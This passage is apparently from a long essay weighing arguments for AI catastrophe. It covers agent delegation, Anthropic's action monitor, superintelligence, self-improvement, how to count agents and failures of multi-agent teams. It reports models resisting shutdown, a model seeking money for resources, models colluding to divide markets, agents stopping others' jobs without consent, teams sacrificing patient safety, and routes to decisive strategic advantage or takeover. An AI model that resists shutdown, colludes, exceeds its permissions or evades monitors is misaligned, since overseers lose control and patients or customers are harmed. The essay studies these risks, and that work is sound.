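- Access controls can give a system only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege.
- Designers can make actions reversible, and make the system return to a safe state when something fails.
- Simpler and more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones.

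Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They compare this to industrialisation, when machines took over much manual labour and many factory workers moved to operating and monitoring them. They add that anyone who has outsourced a software project knows how much of the effort goes into stating exactly what the customer wants. They acknowledge a constant temptation to remove these human stages and let AI complete larger tasks end to end, but they expect the resulting risks to discourage companies from going too far, since poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

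Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the self-driving car industry. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that poor safety contributed to these failures.

Car crashes are unusually visible, though, and investigators can usually tell which company was responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats. Those companies could leave workers and customers to bear the harm from accidents, and regulators had to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis. The market argument therefore gives good reason to expect businesses to avoid agents that often make expensive mistakes.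 It gives less reason to expect them to avoid an agent that works well for years and then fails in a way that harms mostly other people.

### How much people delegated by 2026

Both sides' predictions depend partly on how much work agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this with a "time horizon", based on how long tasks take a human expert. If a model's 50% time horizon is two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually finishes these tasks several times faster than the expert, so the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run unattended.

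Time horizons have grown very quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Opus 3's at about four minutes in March 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements from a set of tasks that included much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

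A model with a week-long time horizon cannot necessarily do every task that takes a person a week. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The human experts also start without the background knowledge that an employee would have. Success varies greatly between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

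Models do worse on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Giving such a system full control of a company's strategy would probably be a mistake.

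People nevertheless delegate a great deal. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research in which people handed over consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated. These figures cover only Claude's users, who are probably keener to delegate than most people. In about 400,000 coding sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. That division fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction well.

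### Delegation inside an AI company

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured. Yang's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn explains that "leads" means that AI does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. By the same measure, Claude had led less than 1% in February.

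The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain. Outsiders also have few ways to check what it implies. Newsroom America describes a METR study that found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

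Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is strong evidence for Gwern's economic argument. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption mainly where errors are dangerous or organisations have to change. An AI company can check much of its own work automatically, and its staff already know how to use the tools.

Agents described as "under human supervision" also take many actions that no person supervises. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and made more than a billion decisions that month. Spending ten seconds approving each one would have taken more than 17,000 full-time staff. Instead, a monitoring system screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Yang notes that this is not the rate of errors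 or dangerous behaviour. It excludes any harmful actions that the monitoring system failed to recognise.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of layered control, but the example also shows how human review can become scarce. The Next Web reports that human review of code had become the constraint on Anthropic's work. The company could hire more reviewers or let AI approve more of the code. Claude's judgement is also improving. At difficult points in real research sessions, its choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As that figure rises, waiting for a person becomes harder to justify.

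### Delegated autonomy and Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's pi agent has a goal that nobody can take away, and it decides how to pursue it and for how long. A coding agent at Anthropic gets its task from a person, works with permissions the company chose, and runs until the task is finished or someone ends it. Both can take thousands of steps without approval, so their behaviour may look similar over a single day.

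Delegation gives a system opportunities to act on instrumental reasons, but those reasons depend on its goals. An agent with a week-long task might benefit from extra computing power during that week. Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number for a similar reason. If the agent cares only about its task, it has no use for computers or money once the task is over. It could still do serious damage in the meantime, as Anthropic's incidents did, but it would not be building up resources for an aim of its own.

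That reassurance no longer holds if training has given the model a lasting goal its developers did not intend. The same permissions would let it pursue that goal during ordinary work, and reviewers who see only part of its output might not notice. Delegating more work to models increases the harm one with such a goal could do, but does not show whether any model has one, so evidence about training and testing becomes more important.

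An assigned goal could also come to resemble the pi agent's. Most tasks that people give to agents have an end, such as a working program or a finished report, but the goal of running a company to maximise its profits has no natural limit or end date. A system with that goal would have reasons to gather money and computers and to stay in operation, even though a person had written the goal and could in principle change it. Drexler's approach would divide the job into bounded tasks, with a fixed budget and a human decision between them. These decisions would take time, which a competitor could save by leaving them out.

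## Superintelligence and the step from intelligence to power

An agent can work without supervision and still be easy to stop. If the pi agent were no cleverer than an ordinary office worker, it would have the same instrumental reasons to gather computers and avoid shutdown, but the people around it could probably outwit it. The single-agent model assumes that advanced AI would be too capable for people to outwit.

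The standard definition of superintelligence, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This leaves open how the system works and whether it is conscious. Other definitions require more than cognitive ability. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and can bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances. MIRI describes AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A system that surpassed humanity in military capacity would be powerful by definition, so anyone who uses MIRI's definition still has to show that a machine with superior reasoning would gain that capacity.

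### A broad and a narrow sense of intelligence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers nearly every kind of thinking, but the orthogonality thesis uses "intelligence" more narrowly, for skill at finding means to ends. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for catastrophe relies on both meanings. They reconstruct it as two premises:

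1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon accept the first premise if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more. They accept the second if it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. But the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both premises.

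If superintelligence means general intelligence that far exceeds people's in nearly every domain, a superintelligent system should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them for ethical reasons, as people can. For example, a person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing.

Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero already has superhuman skill of this kind at board games, and it is harmless because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing system would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system capable of those thoughts could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

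In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its goals, but points out that it would need a standard for comparing them. For example, a paperclip maximiser might wonder whether to preserve ecosystems instead. While it thinks this over, it still wants paperclips, so it asks which goal would lead to more of them, and the answer is usually the goal it already has.

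There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI orders the maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will destroy it and all the paperclips that can be found. If it obeys, the other AI will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal because it expects obeying to leave more paperclips than refusing.

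Häggström's reply works well for an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal. It is less convincing for a system with several conflicting goals, since one goal could give it a reason to revise another, as often happens with people. But such reflection would not necessarily make a system safe. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them. They also grant that a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage. Their dilemma therefore challenges the claim that superintelligence is compatible with any goal, but gives us little reason to expect that a superintelligence's goals would suit us.

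### How a lead could become decisive

Bostrom argued in 2012 that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His 2014 book calls this a decisive strategic advantage, which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". An agent with such an advantage could make itself a singleton.

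The argument depends on how fast AI improves. In the historical cases Bostrom considers, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Suppose one AI project is three months ahead of its closest rival, and both improve at the same rate:

| Time for ability to double | How far ahead the leader is |
|---|---|
| One year | About 19% |
| One month | 8 times as capable |
| One week | About 8,000 times as capable |

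In the first case, the leader would have a useful commercial advantage. In the last, it could perhaps develop weapons or break into its rival's computers before the rival had anything comparable.

In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the lead would be large enough. New technologies usually spread, because a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world and can earn more by selling its invention than by keeping it. Christiano estimates that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. A company with $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive to reach the same output, so this objection has weakened since 2014 as AI companies have grown.

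One participant in the discussion of Grace's summary objected that a project would not need to outproduce the world if it could gain control of something small but important, such as the armed forces. Christiano answered that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and that other people were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let the company take theirs.

Another participant cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred soldiers defeated states with millions of people. Critics pointed out that the Spanish had many local allies and that European diseases killed many of their opponents. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thought the allies made the comparison more relevant, since an AI system could also gain power by advising one side in a human war.

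Great ability does not always bring a strategic advantage. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI program could together accomplish more than all of humanity and still not dominate anyone, if different people controlled different copies. A decisive advantage also would not have to serve a hostile purpose. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that one actor having such an advantage might be useful if countries could not otherwise prevent the use of some cheap doomsday weapon.

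### Could AI improve itself that quickly?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect very fast progress in AI. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines. Those machines could then design even better ones, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion".

Bostrom expresses the idea as a fraction:

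rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of further improvement

If the system does its own design work, effort grows with its intelligence, I. The result then depends on the difficulty:

- If difficulty stays constant, the rate is proportional to I, and growth is exponential.
- If difficulty falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate is proportional to I². Growth is then hyperbolic, which means that the formula reaches infinity within a finite time.
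- If difficulty rises in proportion to I², the rate is proportional to 1/I, and progress slows down.

In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that claims of such rapid growth need extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often stops. For example, a 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

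Thorstad thinks difficulty is much more likely to rise than fall, because researchers find the easy ideas first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Bostrom had supported the second case with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which he assumed engineers had achieved with roughly constant effort. According to economists Thorstad cites, sustaining the doubling took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

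A single slow step can also limit the whole process. If AI did nine-tenths of the work of developing a new system instantly and the rest took as long as before, development would be only ten times as fast. The remaining tenth might be building a chip factory, or the human review that had already become a constraint at Anthropic. Energy and the laws of physics set further limits. Better hardware may not produce a proportional gain in intelligence. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

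MIRI gives reasons to expect machines to go well beyond human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give a system ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best. The Go result is good evidence against a ceiling at the human level, but weaker evidence about the speed of self-improvement. A Go program can play against itself, and every game has a clear winner, while many research ideas have to be tested with slow and expensive experiments.

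Thorstad's history of chip-making also suggests an answer to one of Thorstad's own objections. Chips improved exponentially for decades, even though each improvement was harder than the last, because companies kept increasing their research effort. If AI can supply much more research effort, AI might also improve exponentially, at least for a while. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

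Evidence from 2026 supports the middle position better than either extreme. Claude does a fast-growing share of Anthropic's research and already helps substantially, but an intelligence explosion would require each gain to bring the next one sooner, over many rounds.

Without an intelligence explosion, it is harder to argue that a single agent would become dominant. Thorstad points out that rivals would have more time to catch up and people would have more time to respond. The agent would also have to cause a catastrophe with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking and social influence. Even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably not destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so showing that an AI system could set off some of them is not enough to show that it could do either.

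### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea of superintelligence itself. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, imagines a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can rank species, let alone machines, on a single scale of this kind. They think the important question is how much power a system has, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. (This is close to the ordinary sense of "power", and differs from the power that Turner and colleagues measured.)

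Humans gained most of their power through technology. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but accumulated knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that, in this sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. They consider AI another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, not with people working alone. They see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people with its help.

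Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Greater capability might lead to greater power, and greater power to a loss of human control, so people could intervene at either step. People worried about superintelligence mostly assume that capable systems will gain power, and try to ensure that those systems use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to prevent capable systems from gaining so much power. Nuclear reactors already work this way. Narrow automated tools handle the tasks that are too fast for people, and people keep control of the rest.

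The objection to a single scale is the easiest to answer. An agent that outdid every human team at strategy, scientific research and persuasion could be dangerous even if it was bad at comedy or cooking, and we could recognise this without combining its abilities into one score. Carlsmith's threshold already depends on particular abilities rather than a single score. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence alone gave early humans little power. But people invented their technology by reasoning and by learning from one another, and an AI system that could do research might contribute to both much faster.

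When AI is compared with people who use AI, any improvement in AI also improves the combined team, so the team can never fall far behind. But in chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, the person now adds almost nothing. The comparison also depends on the AI being on the person's side. A company whose best system was working against it could not count on that system's help and would need other systems that it could trust, which might be less capable.

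The proposal to limit AI's power does not depend on knowing how intelligent AI will become. A highly intelligent system with no access to money, weapons or the internet would have to persuade someone to give it access. In 2026, however, a configuration mistake let Anthropic's models reach real companies' computers without having to defeat the safeguards, so limits on power have to withstand ordinary human error as well as attempts by an intelligent system to get around them.

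### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled people are already close to the best possible performance at both. Testing these predictions could show whether AI will far surpass human abilities.

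A scoring rule for forecasts shows why there might be such a limit. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could have, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an average score of 0.21, while a forecaster who says 60% gets 0.22. Most of the error comes from chance, so even perfect reasoning would improve the score only slightly.

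Nobody knows how close people are to that limit, though. A system that found something in the data that people had missed might correctly raise the probability to 90%, and its average score would fall to 0.09.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. It projected that models would match superforecasters in mid-2027. If that trend held, the forecasting prediction was still correct in late 2026, but the gap was closing fast. To refute the prediction, models would have to clearly outperform expert teams, not just match them. That would also show that those teams had not been near the limit.

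The evidence on persuasion is less direct. In a controlled study from 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the other person. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this criticism of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of its tests only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

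Critics also point to people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These deaths raise serious safety concerns, but they do not establish how far a chatbot caused them, or how persuasive chatbots are compared with trained humans. A proper test of the prediction would compare AI with skilled human persuaders when people have something real to lose. Even if the two were equally skilled, AI could have more influence, because a model can hold a million conversations at once and a human fraudster only a few.

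### Famous proofs and ordinary research

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Science and mathematics already offer some cases. People had levelled off at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein shapes, and the AI program AlphaFold reached about 90%. In 2026, one of OpenAI's models disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and other AI systems have found new proofs for long-studied problems. Narayanan and Kapoor consider speed the most notable human limitation, but people had fallen short on these problems even after years of work.

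AI did much worse on Epoch AI's own research, where none of the six models that Hong tested in November 2026 met the standard for staff. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models struggled to identify the most important findings and rated their own output above better work by people.

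One likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof, so thousands of agents can try different approaches, discard the failures and keep the one that works. No such check exists for whether a research report addresses the right question, and a system that overrates its own work will also be bad at choosing among its attempts.

The tasks that could bring an agent power differ in the same way. Hacking resembles mathematics, because an attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, and the agent can try again. Long-term strategy is more like Epoch's research, because feedback is slow and good plans are hard to tell from bad ones. AI could therefore become dangerously good at hacking well before it met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but a plan to dominate the world would also need good strategic judgement.

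## One agent or many

The developer of a system with superhuman abilities would probably run many copies of it at once, possibly thousands, and other companies would have systems of their own. Modelling advanced AI as a single agent means assuming that all these copies and systems would still amount to one agent. To judge that assumption, we need a way to count agents.

### What counts as one agent

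In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a case where it is hard to tell which AI was responsible for misusing a network, or even how many AIs there were. A household in 2030 lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with a cluster of small, cheap models that test the router. Three months later the FBI visits because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The remaining systems all report that they followed instructions, and the small models no longer exist.

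The household could count several different things:

- The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The assistant and its seventeen copies are then one agent.
- A running copy, such as one conversation with its own task and memory. The assistant and its copies are then eighteen agents.
- A character. *The Pando Problem* points out that the weights behind the polite assistant Claude could also support a sneaky character called Fraud. The reverse can happen too. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, notes that a different model can imitate Claude successfully.
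- A team, including its coordinator, shared files and tools.
- A company, including its models and the people who direct them.

The choice may affect how a model behaves as well as how we describe it. A reader's *Literature Review* of *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper on AI identity, reports that changing the boundary a model identified with affected its tendency to act harmfully as much as changing its explicit goals did. As Loi says, a boundary isn't correct just because a model is willing to adopt it.

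Bostrom suggested in 2012 that, for some purposes, it would be better to count software agents by their final goals than by their bodies, memories or personalities. Such agents might be able to copy themselves, swap memories and download skills, so a population of them could be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons.

Suppose a thousand programs share the goal of getting as many digits of pi calculated as possible, no matter which program calculates them. Any of them would accept deletion if that led to more digits, so for most purposes they are one agent. If each program's goal is instead to be the one that calculates the most digits, they could be rivals even with identical weights. Arbel and colleagues call goals of this second kind indexical. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has an indexical goal, because a friend climbing it would not satisfy them.

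Arbel and colleagues also count agents by their goals, because they want to know whom the law should punish. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Betty misbehaves and cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as either succeeds, Anna can take the blame while Betty carries on, so only punishing both will deter them. The law should therefore treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

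The same question affects Bostrom's argument about self-preservation. Ending one conversation hardly threatens a goal that all copies of a model share, but it is a real shutdown if each conversation has its own goal. When Palisade Research told models that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. This evidence is weak because the results of these experiments depend so much on wording.

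Counting agents by their goals fits the argument for catastrophe best, because that argument is about what AI systems will try to achieve. This is difficult in practice because nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. They proved that the equations describing how fluids move can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at the same time, and it finished about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. How many agents solved the problem depends on what we count:

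| What we count | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Sets of weights | One at a time, but OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through |
| Running copies | About 10,000 |
| Groups that could exchange messages | One found the proof, while others worked separately |
| Shared goals | One, if every agent wanted only a solution |
| Companies | One, including the staff who directed the work |

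The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, but they also worked alone for long stretches. They produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 48,000 for every message.

People at OpenAI made several of the major decisions. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations always behave well and other groups to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. Staff also used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

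The successful group therefore had the unity of purpose that the single-agent model requires, but the purpose came from OpenAI. The example shows that thousands of copies can work towards one end for days, but not that they would choose a common end for themselves. If training had given the AI model a lasting goal of its own, though, all the copies might have shared that too.

### Why many systems might act as one

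Groups of AI systems have some advantages over human organisations. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems can exchange information very quickly, and that copies of one model are less likely than people to have conflicting aims. A single coordinator could in principle deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers. The group might also have goals that none of its members has, as a corporation can.

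Agents that are alike can also find it harder to coordinate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents running the same model each chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. When all nine saw the same number in their prompts, groups running a model called Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average, and none of the 24 groups completed all eight. When each agent saw a different number, the average rose to 7.25, and nine groups completed all eight. Agents with the same information tended to make the same choice and get in each other's way. Giving them different numbers is an easy way to help them spread out, but someone has to do it.

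A singleton is a single authority that no rival can challenge, and even systems with different goals could end up under one. Whether a singleton exists depends on control rather than the number of minds. Ten thousand copies with the same goal could form a singleton, but a superintelligence would not be one if it had strong rivals. The most familiar route to a singleton is for the first superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

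Separate agents could also become one by agreement. Bostrom notes that agents able to change their own goals openly could enforce deals this way. Suppose the pi agent and a paperclip maximiser each control half of the world's computers. A war would destroy many of them, so both agents might do better by adopting the same new goal, which values digits and paperclips equally. Once each had checked that the other had changed, they would have no reason to fight and would in effect be one agent. People cannot rewrite their goals or open them to inspection, so they could not join on the same terms. If people also had little that the two agents needed, the deal might leave them out completely.

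Such a deal between AI systems would require each to verify the other's goals, which researchers cannot yet do for any advanced model. But systems can act together against people's interests without a deal. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models running competing businesses divided up a market or reduced competition, although nobody had told them to. Each model pursued its assigned goal, and the harm came from how they interacted.

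Competition might also produce unified agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine companies that people own but AI systems run. Such a company needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so its AI managers have reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Companies that don't do this waste their resources and eventually close, and the survivors behave more and more like single agents. This pressure is plausible but may work slowly, since human companies often survive for decades with a lot of internal conflict.

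### Why general ability might be spread over many systems

Tomašev and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task people can routinely do. They think it may first appear in a network of systems that each lack it, which they call "patchwork AGI". In their example, a group of agents can produce a financial report even if no member could do so alone. One agent receives the request, asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results.

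The main reason Tomašev and colleagues give is economic. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. That creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. This resembles Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, but Tomašev and colleagues are most concerned with a network that nobody designed as a whole.

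If they are right, general ability would not come with a single set of final goals, and there might be no single agent to fear. There would also be no single system to test. A better method for dividing up tasks could suddenly make the network much more capable, even if every agent in it stayed the same. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) makes the same point and concludes that tests of individual agents would miss such a change. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve.

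AI systems built by rival developers or specialised for different tasks could make people safer if they checked one another. An agent with a dangerous plan would then have to deceive the other systems or win them over. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers misses a dangerous plan one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies that miss the same plans, all three will miss it one time in ten, which is no better than a single checker.

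### Teams that behave worse than their members

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether groups of well-behaved agents behave well together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. It used five of Anthropic's models and usually ran each version about 30 times.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both, so the experiment measured which goal they sacrificed. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the safety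 goal, would bring the average cost to $1,445.

The single agent worked alone, while in the team a project manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

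More capable models did not always have the larger gap. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A model's behaviour on its own, or even in one kind of team, therefore did not reliably predict its behaviour in another kind of team.

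Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Coders in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the problem when they noticed it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This kind of analysis cannot prove what caused the gap, and the same explanation worked less well for the news task.

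Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, which counts against the hope that AI systems will keep one another safe just by working together. The most reliable solution was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. The study covers only Claude models, but it shows that a group can produce a dangerous result even when no member has a bad goal. The coders mostly did what they were asked and left the rest alone, which is how a safe agent should behave in other circumstances.

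All the agents in that study had the same goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that worked for different people and had to share something. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, with a team in which each person had a separate agent. These are the results for two models when the team members could send each other messages:

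| Setting | Measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a deadline | Value of completed work, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

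In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip for which one person had made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the team did. Team members often placed the order before reading a message that mentioned the request.

The teams failed in different ways. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. These takeovers look like a small version of the conflict over resources that Bostrom describes. But runs with takeovers usually completed more valuable work in total, so some of the agents may have been trying to set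 sensible priorities. (Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.)

A group of agents can do well without a single coordinator. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, above the 84% it reached with a coordinator but without those instructions. But several of the best remedies in the two studies put one agent in charge, which makes a team more like a single agent. Businesses that want their teams of agents to work will have a reason to do this too. That should reduce accidents like those in the sepsis task, but it would also give a coordinator with a bad goal much more influence.

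### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control to AI systems that never try to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but much of that influence depends on the institutions needing them.

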